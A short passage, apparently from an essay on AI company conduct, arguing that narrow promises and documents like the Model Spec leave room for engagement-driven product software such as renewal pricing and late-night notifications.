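A company can also keep a narrow promise not to pursue one goal while pursuing a similar one. OpenAI could avoid optimising for time spent and still try to get more people to open ChatGPT each day, as it did in late 2025. The Model Spec and the constitution also mainly govern what the models write. Separate software could set the office worker's renewal price and send her notification at 10:50 p.m., and a company could change that software without changing either document.
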